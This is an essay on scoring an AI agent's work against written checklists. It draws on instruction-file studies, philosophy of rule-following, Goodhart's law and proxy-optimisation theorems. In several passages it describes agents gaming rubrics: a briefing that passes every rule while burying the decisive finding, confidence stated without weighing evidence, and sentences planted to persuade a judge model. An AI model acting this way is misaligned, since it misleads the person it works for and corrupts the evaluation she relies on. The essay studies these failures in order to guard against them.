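# Written checklists and unwritten standards in evaluating an agent that works for one person

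## What a checklist score measures

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools and carry out multi-step tasks on its own. A person who gives an agent recurring work, such as writing code or summarising research, usually has standards for that work and commonly passes them on as written rules. The agent reads the rules before it starts, and afterwards a program or a second language model scores the finished work against them. A high score is evidence that the work satisfies the rules. It is also evidence that the work satisfies the person if the rules contain enough of her standards, but she may not know whether they do.

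### Instruction files

The rules sit in an instruction file, a text file that the agent reads before working. Coding agents have made three file names common. AGENTS.md is an open format that its site, *AGENTS.md*, calls a "README for agents" and says is used by more than 60,000 open-source projects. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of every session. Anthropic's documentation says a user can keep one in a shared project and a personal one that applies to every project on her machine. A SKILL.md file holds guidance for one kind of task. The agent first sees only the file's name and a short description, and opens the full text when the task seems to call for it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* compares writing a SKILL.md file to writing an onboarding guide for a new hire.

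A new hire, though, also gets her drafts back with corrections. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, makes this point about software projects, where human contributors learn the norms through review but a coding agent often starts without that history. Zarzycki examined 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in 26.3% of them. The instructions that take the place of a review history have a median length of 818 words, about two pages, and 98.2% of the sets contain at least one rule. The study covers only public projects, most of which presumably have several contributors, so it excludes private files in which one person instructs her own agent.

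The file's content enters the agent's prompt, the text from which the model works, and stays there for the whole session (*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, 2026). Claude Code adds a sentence telling the model that it "MUST follow them exactly as written" (quoted in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, 2026). Anthropic's user documentation calls the file "context, not enforced configuration". The two descriptions are compatible, since even an emphatic sentence in a prompt is only input to a model. To block an action outright, a user has to set up a hook, a small program that runs before the agent acts. Researchers can measure how often agents comply with their files.

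### From rules to a score

A short script can count words or run a test suite. For rules that require some reading, people use a judge model, a language model that grades work either one rule at a time or as a whole. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that adapt to individual users, lists both methods, with rule-based checks for explicit requirements that a program can verify and judge models for matters such as tone and satisfaction. Anthropic offers checklist grading as a feature of its hosted agents, described in its *Define outcomes*. The user writes a rubric (the machine-learning word for a checklist), a separate grader reports which criteria passed or failed, and the agent revises its work in response.

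The usual checklist score is a weighted share of the rules that the work meets:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of rule $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader finds the rule met and 0 if not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) use a slightly more general form of this score to train models in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In their version, a criterion with negative weight describes a fault, and an answer that avoids the fault gets credit equal to the weight's absolute value. Both forms give a score between 0 and 1.

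Consider an invented example. An editor has an agent write research briefings for readers who face a decision. Her instruction file holds five rules:

1. The conclusion stands in the first two sentences.
2. Every figure has a primary source.
3. The briefing has at most 800 words.
4. It lists the counter-arguments.
5. It states a level of confidence.

She would also reject any briefing that hides the one finding that would change the reader's decision. No rule covers this because her human writers did not do it, so she never needed to write one.

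A city's transport office now wants to know whether to buy forty electric buses. The agent's briefing recommends the purchase in its opening sentence, gives a primary source for each figure, takes 740 words, lists four counter-arguments and states high confidence. A subordinate clause under the fourth counter-argument mentions that the buses covered 150 kilometres on a charge in a January trial. The city's longest daily route is 190 kilometres. With every weight set to 1, this "buried briefing" scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 1. The editor's overall verdict, her judgement of the whole piece without the checklist, is to reject it. She then gets a second version, which opens with the advice to wait and gives the winter range as the reason in its second sentence. This "long briefing" breaks only the length rule, at 860 words, so it scores 4/5, or 0.8. She accepts it.

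Changing the weights cannot fix the ranking. The buried briefing passes every rule, so it scores 1 whatever the weights are, and the long briefing scores less than 1 as long as the word limit has any weight. If the editor adds a sixth rule against hiding the decisive finding, also with a weight of 1, each briefing passes five of the six rules and they tie at 0.83. The long briefing scores higher only if the new rule weighs more than the word limit. Even then, hiding the finding only lowers a briefing's score, while she considers it grounds for rejection. To reproduce her verdict, she would have to fail any briefing that breaks the new rule, however many points it earns on the others.

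### Four groups of standards

It helps to group the editor's standards by how far she has got in writing them down, because the fix for a poor or misleading score differs between groups.

| Group | Example from the editor's standards |
|---|---|
| Written and checkable | At most 800 words |
| Written but hard to check | Counter-arguments listed, if she means the serious ones |
| Statable but never written | No hiding of the finding that would change the decision |
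| Tacit | A sense that a briefing argues toward a conclusion fixed in advance, though she cannot say what in the text gives it away |

The user's unwritten standards are everything that affects her verdict but is not in the rules. Some of these standards are tacit, meaning she cannot state them even when asked.

Checking a word limit takes no judgement, so it is often sensible to leave the job to a tool other than the language model. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) advises projects to move rules that a formatter or code analyser can enforce out of the prose and into that tool. For the editor, this would mean a script that sends back any briefing over 800 words before she sees it. Every briefing she received would then meet the limit, but she would never have received the long one that she liked, so this kind of enforcement suits rules to which the person really wants no exceptions.

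Rules that are hard to check need rewriting. The sample file on the *AGENTS.md* site includes both "Single quotes, no semicolons" and "Use functional patterns where possible". A program can check the quotation marks, but the grader has to decide what counts as "where possible". Anthropic's documentation recommends instructions concrete enough to verify, such as "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly". The replacement is easier to check but covers less, since code can have two-space indentation throughout and still be a mess. Whatever the rewriting drops will still affect the person's verdict, but as an unwritten standard. Kearns gives an example that loses less, in which the file replaces "Follow existing patterns" with the name of one existing piece of code that new code of the same kind should follow. The editor could likewise attach a briefing whose counter-arguments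 she considers serious, and the judge model could compare new briefings with it.

In Zarzycki's census of instruction files, language models classified only 3.5% of directives as vague, although 40.5% of repositories had at least one vague directive. If those classifications are reliable, most written instructions are concrete. That may reflect good practice, but it may also reflect people writing down what is easy to write down. The count is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

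If a person could state a standard but never has, the standard can be found and added to the checklist. Anthropic's *Outcomes* asserts that most of what users say while correcting drafts is feedback they "could have written down before the agent started". This is a vendor's generalisation, and it is easier to believe in hindsight. The editor could have written a rule about hidden findings had she thought of it, but people usually think of such rules after a failure. Anthropic's documentation tells users to add to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, and Kearns likewise treats a correction that reviewers keep repeating as a hint that an instruction is missing. Zarzycki found that projects had edited 81.8% of the instruction sets after creating them. This is consistent with people adding rules after failures, though a changed build command would explain an edit just as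 well.

Asking the editor for more rules does not work when her standards are tacit. If pressed, she may invent a rule, such as a ban on the word "clearly", that has little to do with why she disliked a briefing. But she can still judge briefings, so she can read a share of them herself and keep the ones she accepted and rejected as examples for the agent or the judge model. It is also hard to know beforehand that a standard is tacit. Comparing two briefings side by side, or answering a well-chosen question, may help her state a rule she did not know she had.

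### Why the score and the verdict disagree

The most obvious cause of a disagreement is that the grader misapplied a rule. Mahmoud and colleagues had several candidate graders mark a small model's answers criterion by criterion and compared the marks with the majority vote of three stronger models. On medical questions, GPT-5 agreed with the majority on 92.6% of the marks, GPT-4o-mini on 82.9% and the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on 61.9%. Nearly all of Qwen's errors were on the lenient side. A grader is less likely to get a whole checklist right than a single item. If the same rates held for the editor's five rules and the errors were independent, GPT-5 would mark all five correctly on about 68% of her briefings, and GPT-4o-mini on about 39%. These figures are only a rough guide, because newer graders may well do better and medical criteria differ from an editor's. Among wrongly awarded passes,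 the most common error Mahmoud and colleagues found was passing an answer that met only part of a criterion. A grader would make this error if it passed one of the editor's briefings when only eleven of its twelve figures had a primary source.

A disagreement can also arise when every mark is correct, because the rules omit something. This is true of the buried briefing and of the long one, where the word limit lacks an exception that the editor would readily grant. If the editor had written that her readers have about five minutes, a grader might have seen that sixty extra words do little harm, but 74.0% of the directives in Zarzycki's census come without a reason. Mahmoud and colleagues separate omission from grader error by asking strong judge models to compare the same pairs of answers with and without the checklist. If an answer wins with the checklist but loses without it, and the judges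 have applied the criteria properly, the criteria are probably at fault.

They also suggest why the gaps tend to be where they are. A rubric writer can list the facts and disclaimers an answer should contain, but it is much harder to list all the ways an answer can mislead, ramble or overstate. In the rubrics they analysed, 90.2% of the weight went to things that should be present. The editor's checklist is similar. Four of her five rules require something to be present, and the rule she lacks is about something to avoid.

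The editor's own verdicts may also be inconsistent. Perhaps she rejected the buried briefing at the end of a long day and would accept it next week. Comparing judge models can't settle this, because the inconsistency would be hers. She needs to estimate her self-agreement, which is how often she gives the same verdict when she sees the same case again. Suppose she repeats her verdict 82% of the time, and each verdict departs from her settled view with probability $e$, independently of the others. Two verdicts agree when both reflect the settled view or both depart from it, so $(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.82$, which gives $e = 0.1$ (taking the root below one half). A score that tracked her settled view perfectly would then match any single verdict only 90% of the time, so a gap of ten percentage points between scores and verdicts would be no evidence against her rules.

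The editor can separate these causes with little work. She first marks the briefing against the five rules by hand. If her marks differ from the judge model's, the model has probably made a mistake. If they agree, she puts the briefing aside and rereads it some weeks later, mixed in with others. If she rejects it again, that suggests the rules leave something out. One case proves little, and she may remember the briefing or have changed her mind for good reasons, so she would want to repeat this with a few dozen briefings.

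This procedure tests the score against the editor's overall verdict because she wrote her rules to describe in advance which briefings she would accept. When a rule conflicts with a considered verdict, as the word limit does with the long briefing, she will normally amend the rule. But the checklist can sometimes be closer to her standards than her verdict is. She does not open all twelve sources when she reads a briefing through, and a judge model with access to them might. If it finds that a source contradicts the figure attributed to it, she will want to withdraw her acceptance. She may also accept a briefing because she likes its conclusion, and people write rules for themselves partly to prevent this.

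Mahmoud and colleagues describe their panel of judge models as a stronger reference but explicitly not as ground truth, and the same caution applies to a person's verdict. Xu and colleagues describe human preferences as often implicit, dependent on context and changing during interaction, so even the editor's settled view may have changed between two readings. A verdict that she gives after seeing the checklist results, and repeats on a second reading, is a better reference than her first impression, though it takes her more time. When a team shares an instruction file, there may be no single verdict to consult, because its members can each be consistent and still disagree about a briefing.

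## Philosophical arguments about standards that cannot be fully written

The editor can add a missing rule after each failure, but philosophers have given several reasons to think that she would never finish. Their arguments prove quite different things, and some prove less than their reputation suggests.

### Knowing without being able to say

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, claimed that there are "things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps her balance with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how she does it. People recognize a familiar face at a glance, but any description they give of it would fit millions of others. Polanyi mentions that the British police assembled a likeness from the features a witness chose out of a file of 550, but used it as only one clue among others.

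Polanyi explains this in terms of attention. A person relies on many small cues to attend to a whole, such as a face, and loses sight of it when she turns to the cues themselves. He also reports an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after some of these. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right syllables but named the wrong ones when questioned. If the editor is like them, the reasons she gives for a rejection may be false as well as incomplete.

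None of this shows that the editor's standards cannot be put into words. Polanyi concedes that motion studies, which break a skilled movement into its parts, can identify some of what the performer could not say. Similarly, an assistant that has compared fifty of the editor's rejections could state a standard that she cannot. It might find, for example, that the briefings she considers biased all take their counter-arguments from a single weak source. Polanyi replies that such analysis is always incomplete, because it yields only maxims, and applying a maxim takes skill. But that is a separate claim about all rules, including those a person can state perfectly well, and it needs its own argument. Preston (2022) holds that Polanyi was wrong to see one common pattern in all his cases. Recognising a face is closer to the editor's work than riding a bicycle is.

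### Applying a rule

*Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1946) argues that knowing rules is not the same as being able to apply them. Ryle imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The stupid player learns them all by heart and still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to act on it. Giving him another rule for applying the maxims would not be enough, because he would have to apply that rule too. If applying a rule always took another rule, he could never make a move.

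The editor could run into this regress with her fourth rule. Suppose the agent lists weak counter-arguments, so she writes that it must list the serious ones. It chooses badly, so she explains that a counter-argument is serious if it could change the reader's decision. The agent now has to recognise what could change a decision, and she can try to define that as well. Each addition may improve the briefings, but at some point the agent has to apply an instruction without further instructions on how to do so.

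The regress proves only that people must be able to use some skills without guiding instructions, which is the conclusion Hertzberg (2023) draws in *Acting Automatically*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* also reads Ryle narrowly, as denying that an action is intelligent only because an inner act of considering truths accompanies it. Ryle wrote that it is "always possible in principle, if not in practice" to state the reasons for what a skilled person does, so he did not think that skill has content that cannot be stated. The practical obstacle he describes is an ordinary one. Giving good advice requires the ability to abstract, to express oneself and to impress the listener, and a person who does the work well may lack these abilities, so an excellent editor may write poor rules.

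A language model also brings more to the rules than Ryle's stupid chess player does. It has learned from a lot of text how people use words like "serious", and it may often apply them as the editor would. Only measurement can show how often it does, and the same is true of the judge model that scores the work. The regress argument implies that no written standard can be complete enough to make this measurement unnecessary.

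Two people can confidently apply the same rule and do different things. Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, describes a pupil who has learned to continue number series on orders such as "+2", with exercises up to 1000. When the teacher tells him to continue, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, and the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples does not help, because they are consistent with what he did. A fuller statement of the rule does not help either, because he could also interpret that in an unexpected way.

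Saul Kripke turned this into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the steps. Suppose a person has only ever added numbers below 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", defined as

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

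All her past answers fit both addition and quaddition, but for 68 and 57 addition gives 125 and quaddition gives 5. The sceptic asks which fact about her made "plus" mean addition rather than quaddition. If she says she had a general rule in mind, he reinterprets the words of that rule too. Better records would not help her, because he already grants her a perfect memory of everything she has done and thought.

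The editor's past verdicts are also consistent with alternatives that are far less outlandish. Suppose there are ten kinds of briefing that she has never received, each of which she might accept or reject. Then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 standards agree with all her verdicts so far. A learner that prefers simple patterns will discard most of them, often rightly. Kripke denies that appealing to simplicity answers the sceptic, because simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses about what she meant but doesn't explain what makes one of them true.

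Kripke's argument applies to addition and to the editor's 800-word limit as much as to her feeling for bias, so it does not show that her standards are peculiarly hard to write down. Wittgenstein's response is that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that they show this grasp in what they do. People who have had the same training go on in the same way, and mathematicians do not quarrel over whether someone has followed a rule. The word limit causes no trouble because practically everyone agrees about counting, but editors agree much less about bias, so a rule against it settles fewer cases.

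### Wording and purpose

The problem also arises in law. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the unclear ones its penumbra. He argued that in the penumbra a judge cannot deduce the answer from the word "vehicle" and has to consider what the rule ought to achieve.

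Lon Fuller replied in the same year, in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, with a case that seems to fall within the rule's core. Local patriots want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park. A truck is clearly a vehicle, yet few people would think the ban was meant for memorials. Fuller concluded that readers consult a rule's purpose even when the wording seems clear. They rarely notice doing so because the wording and purpose usually agree.

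The bicycle and the memorial are open cases, which are new cases where the written rules produce no answer, conflicting answers, or an answer that goes against their purpose. The editor's long briefing resembled the memorial because the word limit plainly excluded it, but the purpose of the limit gave little reason to exclude it.

Fuller's example does not show that the editor should always put a rule's purpose above its wording. If the agent may exceed the word limit whenever it judges that the purpose allows this, she will probably receive many 1,100-word briefings, each with a plausible excuse. She might reasonably prefer that the agent always follow the limit, even though the limit will sometimes be wrong.

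Writing the purpose into the instruction file would help with many open cases, but a purpose can also leave cases undecided. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gives the example of an electric toy car in a park where vehicles are banned. The people who made the rule wanted peace and quiet, and had not considered whether to give up some of it for children's enjoyment. When the toy car arrives they have to choose, and their choice makes their original aim more definite. The editor is better placed than a court, since she made the rules herself and the agent can ask her what she wants, but she may not have an answer ready.

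### Which standards are really tacit

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), sorts tacit knowledge by what keeps people from stating it. "Relational" knowledge is knowledge that people could state but have not, perhaps because it is secret or they assume everyone knows it. "Somatic" knowledge depends on the body. Physicists can write down how a bicycle stays upright, but a rider cannot work through the equations in time. Collins argues that if bicycles fell over slowly enough, people could ride them by following written instructions. "Collective" knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by taking part in it. His example is cycling in traffic, which requires a feel for what local drivers expect.

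The editor's ban on hidden findings is relational knowledge, since she had never needed to state it. Her sense that a briefing argues toward a foregone conclusion is somewhat like somatic knowledge, because she cannot observe how she reaches it. But the limits of the human body don't prevent this judgment from being written as a rule, so someone else might find one. Much of the rest is collective knowledge, such as what counts as a primary source or a serious counter-argument. She learned this from her profession, and a model trained on the writing of many professionals may have learned part of it without her help.

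The remaining standards are hers alone, such as a dislike of rhetorical questions that other good editors do not share. They have no obvious place in Collins's scheme, because they are preferences more than knowledge. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats a judgement about a text as the sum of four parts: what a program can check, what people can put into words, a shared part that the written criteria miss, and a remainder labelled "noise & personal preference". Grouping noise with personal preference is sensible when the target is what many judges have in common. For an agent that works for one editor, though, her personal preferences are part of the target, and only the noise should be excluded. The gap between written criteria and actual judgements, when estimated across many judges, may be larger or smaller than the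 gap for her.

Collins's relational category also supports the deflationary reply that most standards go unwritten for mundane reasons. Suppose the editor needs fifteen minutes to write and test a rule against a fault that occurs in one briefing in a hundred, and ten minutes to send such a briefing back. At fifty briefings a year, the rule would save her five minutes a year, so she would need three years to recover the time she spent on it. She could state the rule today but has good reason to leave it out, so a missing rule is poor evidence that a standard cannot be put into words.

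A person who cannot put a standard into words can still teach it by example. Polanyi's medical students learn diagnosis at the bedside, and Ryle recommends exercises that a teacher corrects. Wittgenstein goes further, writing that when he teaches someone by examples and practice, "I do not communicate less to him than I know myself". Spangher and colleagues found that models trained on examples predict some preferences that their written criteria miss, though they do not claim that the difference is tacit knowledge.

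The deflationary reply is largely right about the agent, but less so about the score. If the editor uses examples to teach her agent to avoid foregone conclusions, her briefings improve, but their score on the five rules may not change. Examples can also mislead the agent. If all the biased briefings in her collection happen to be long, it may learn only to write short ones.

### One person's verdict on a new case

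Suppose the agent writes another briefing on the electric buses and reports that they would fail to complete the longest route on 22 days a year. It calculated this number itself from weather records, which it attaches. The editor's second rule requires a primary source for every figure. Her human writers never made such calculations, and she has never considered whether one counts as a source. Did her standard already contain an answer?

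In the solution Kripke offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, a community may say that someone means addition if her answers agree with its own often enough and her errors are not bizarre. Wittgenstein writes that following a rule is a practice, and that thinking one is following a rule is different from following it. He imagines a diarist who writes "S" whenever a certain private sensation returns, and who can check his entries only against his own impression. For this diarist, "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and Wittgenstein concludes that we can't talk about "right" in such a case. The editor seems to have a similar problem if only her verdict counts.

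The editor is only partly like the diarist, whose sign refers to something nobody else can know. She writes her rules in ordinary English, about briefings anyone can read, so a colleague can learn her standards and catch her misapplying them. If she accepts the buried briefing because she overlooked the January trial, she has made a mistake by her own standard and will presumably admit it. Other people have a say in what "primary source" means. But they have no authority over how much a hidden finding should matter in a briefing she commissioned, and they can tell her only what other editors would do about the calculation. If there is a correct answer on these two points, it has to come from her.

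The editor's settled dispositions might fix her standard. On this view, her standard covers the calculation if she would have given a definite verdict had anyone asked her last month. Wittgenstein allows that a teacher who says he already knew that 1002 should follow 1000 would have given that answer if asked. One advantage of the view is that the editor's agreement with herself provides some evidence about her dispositions. However, the view has trouble accounting for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Kripke's objection with a person who always forgets to carry and so answers that 19 + 19 is 28. If her dispositions fix what she means by "+", she means some other function and her answer is right. Likewise, if the editor tends to go easy on conclusions she likes, the view makes this leniency part of her standard. Kripke also objects that dispositions are finite while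 addition covers infinitely many numbers. This matters less for an editor, who will only ever see a limited number of briefings.

One can leave room for error by instead using the verdict she would endorse on reflection. She might at first want to reject the calculation, then remember that she wanted sources so that readers could check the figures, and they can check this one. Her second verdict is more likely to express her standard. Yet it is unclear how long she should reflect and with what information. If she would accept the calculation after talking to a statistician but reject it after talking to a lawyer, reflection leads to two different verdicts. Choosing the conditions under which she judges correctly would be circular. Reflection may also change her standard instead of revealing it, much as people's criteria can drift while they grade.

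The remaining possibility is that there is no fact about whether a new case meets her standard until she decides. Wittgenstein comes close to this when he remarks that it would almost be more correct to speak of a new decision at every stage than of an intuition. George Wilson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that what people mean by an expression "gets settled only over the course of time". Critics have objected that his view risks collapsing into subjectivism. It is hard to believe that every new case is undecided in this way. A briefing on trams may be new, but the editor does not decide afresh whether hiding the decisive finding is a fault in it. The view is much more plausible for the calculation or for Hart's toy car.

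It seems best to let the answer vary with the case. If the editor gives the same verdict on several occasions and keeps to it after reflection, we can reasonably say that her standard already covered the case. As a further check, if several colleagues who know only her past verdicts independently predict the new one, her practice probably contained the answer before anyone asked. Their predictions would be evidence of her standard, but they would not have the authority that Kripke's solution gives to a community.

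If she keeps wavering however carefully she thinks, she does not yet have a standard for the agent to follow. Suppose she would accept the calculation half the time and reject it otherwise, unpredictably. No agent could then expect to match her verdict more than half the time, and its misses would not count against it. The agent would do better to ask her before it writes the briefing and record her answer as a new rule.

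## How optimising an incomplete checklist can lower quality

Gaps in the editor's rules do limited damage while the score only describes the briefings she receives, but they can do more once she or the agent tries to raise it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it "for control purposes". Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong version, in which it harms the goal. In the paper's model, the outcome depends on how common very large gaps between measure and goal are. If they are common enough, the top-scoring work may score so well because of such a gap, as the buried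 briefing did with its perfect score.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimisation can break the link between a goal and the measure used as its proxy.

Regressional Goodhart needs only an imprecise score. Suppose the agent writes twenty drafts and the editor takes the one that the judge model scores highest. That draft is probably better than average, but marking error has probably raised its score too. If quality and marking error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a draft that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point better. The editor still gains by choosing it, but by less than the score suggests. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this hardly seems to be what the original law was about. Regressional Goodhart is certainly the mildest of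 the four types.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leaves the range in which the proxy worked. Suppose the editor's past briefings ran from 600 to 1,200 words and the shorter ones were better, so she replaces her word limit with a bonus for every word saved. An agent that maximised the bonus would submit a briefing of ninety words, far below that range. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this mechanism as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because typical outputs cause no trouble and behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases. The fixed limit of 800 words is safer, since an agent already under it gains nothing by cutting further.

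The editor's fifth rule, on stating a level of confidence, is vulnerable to causal Goodhart. Her human writers usually stated their confidence after weighing the evidence, so the statement was a sign of a good briefing. An agent told to state its confidence can do so without weighing the evidence, and the buried briefing declared high confidence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example about length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a model that scores answers may learn to favour long ones, but padding an answer does not make it more informative.

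In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. An agent trained to earn passes might similarly learn to add a sentence assuring the judge model that every source is primary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treated its models as too weak for such strategies but warned that later models might manage them. The other three mechanisms can operate even if none of the agent's behaviour is aimed at the grader.

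### Dividing a fixed amount of effort

A small calculation explains why a checklist might help at first and do harm later, which these mechanisms don't yet explain. Suppose an agent has 10 units of effort for a briefing and puts $a$ of them into qualities on the checklist and $b = 10 - a$ into qualities that are not on it. True quality is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, but the grader sees only $\sqrt{a}$, a running total rather than a share between 0 and 1. The square roots represent diminishing returns. For example, an agent checking sources catches the worst errors in the first hour and very little in the tenth.

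| Effort on listed qualities | Effort on unlisted qualities | Visible score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

An agent that starts at $a = 2$ has been neglecting the listed qualities, and moving effort to them makes the briefing better. The briefing keeps improving until $a = 5$, because each unit up to that point adds more to the listed qualities than it takes from the unlisted ones. Between 5 and 8 the briefing gets worse but is still better than it was at the start. After 8 the editor would have been better off without the checklist. The last unit lowers true quality the most, by 0.84, while raising the visible score by 0.16.

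The visible score rises throughout, so she cannot use it to decide when to stop. If she compared scores with her own verdicts early on, while $a$ went from 2 to 5, she would see both rise and might wrongly conclude that it was safe to optimise harder.

Few agents pursue a score to the exclusion of everything else. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent whose behaviour reflects partly the evaluation and partly the person's real objective, with a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for the influence of the evaluation. If the evaluation gives the listed qualities their true weight, the agent in the effort example maximises $\sqrt{a} + (1-\lambda)\sqrt{b}$, and the solution is

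$$\frac{a}{b} = \frac{1}{(1-\lambda)^2}$$

When $\lambda$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the agent spends 9.9 units on the listed qualities instead of 8, and true quality falls from 4.24 to 3.46.

Wang and Huang prove under general assumptions that an agent of this kind falls short of the best possible result whenever the evaluation omits something, and they conclude that reward hacking is a "structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". But the shortfall can be small. With $\lambda = 0.2$, quality in the effort example is 4.44, within 1% of the best possible 4.47. They also argue that the problem grows as an agent gets more tools, because every pair of tools that work together adds something that can go wrong, and evaluators cannot keep up with the number of pairs. But this argument concerns only the number of omitted qualities, many of which may matter little to the editor.

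### Optimising a proxy that leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general result about incomplete objectives. In their model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world but gives a robot a proxy that counts only some of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond a certain point the robot can increase one only by reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

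If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a listed attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Reaching the floor need not be a disaster, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask when the person is sure to end up worse off. They find two main conditions. The first is that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns ensure this if the benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, benefits and resource costs add up across attributes, and increasing an attribute never takes almost no resources. The second is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. When both conditions hold, her utility eventually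 falls below any given level, whatever method the robot uses and whichever attributes she listed. In their example, a recommendation service could optimise any two of four attributes, including advertising revenue and community well-being. For every pair, continued optimisation eventually left total utility lower than at the start.

The effort example has shared resources and diminishing returns, but its floor is not very low, since quality never falls below 3.16. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that the theorem establishes harm only if floors are low, and they might not be. In one of his examples, a person values the sum of two features and starts with 2 of each. Maximising one feature alone takes it to about 4.25 and the other to 0, so the total rises from 4 to about 4.25. If she had started with 3 of each, the total would have fallen. He also points out that the theorem excludes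 cases where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although a proxy can clearly do harm in such cases.

He proposes a simpler condition. Suppose some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and every state with that feature at its minimum is worse for the person than the present one. Then optimising the proxy will eventually leave her worse off than she is now. The effort example meets this condition from any starting point with some effort on both sides, because $(\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b})^2 = 10 + 2\sqrt{ab}$, which is more than 10 unless $a$ or $b$ is zero.

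How far quality can fall depends largely on what the editor's agent does well without being told. A language model has learned from a great deal of competent prose, so it will probably keep writing grammatical sentences however hard she pushes it on sources. If habits like this kept at least 3 units of effort on unlisted qualities, the agent could never go past $a = 7$, where quality is 4.38, still above the initial 4.24. But no such habit seems to keep a decisive finding prominent, and the agent can move it into a subordinate clause without making the prose less polished.

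Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the harm disappears if the robot holds the omitted attributes constant, since any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. The editor can approximate this by telling the agent to fix whatever fails a criterion and leave the rest of the text alone. They also suggest repeatedly updating the proxy to cover what matters most at the moment. In the effort example, this would mean listing the neglected qualities once $a$ reached 5. Neth replies that a person who could measure every attribute well enough to do this would hardly need a proxy. He suggests stopping when things seem to be getting worse overall, which requires only a sense of whether they are improving or declining. The editor can judge this as long as she keeps reading briefings.

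### Paying workers for what can be measured

Economists studied a similar problem in contracts for human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In the model, a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one she cannot. If the worker puts some effort into both and risk plays no part, the best rate of bonus for the measured task is

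$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and $B_2$ is the same for the unmeasured task. $C_{12}$ is how much work on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly the cost of further effort on the unmeasured task rises as the worker does more of it. The bonus should be smaller when the tasks compete for the worker's attention ($C_{12}$ is positive) and larger when work on one makes the other easier ($C_{12}$ is negative).

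A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but may be unable to measure his attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, and the builder can shift his effort freely, any bonus for punctuality would draw all his effort to finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the homeowner should then pay a fixed wage, provided that the builder is willing to do a fair amount of work without a bonus.

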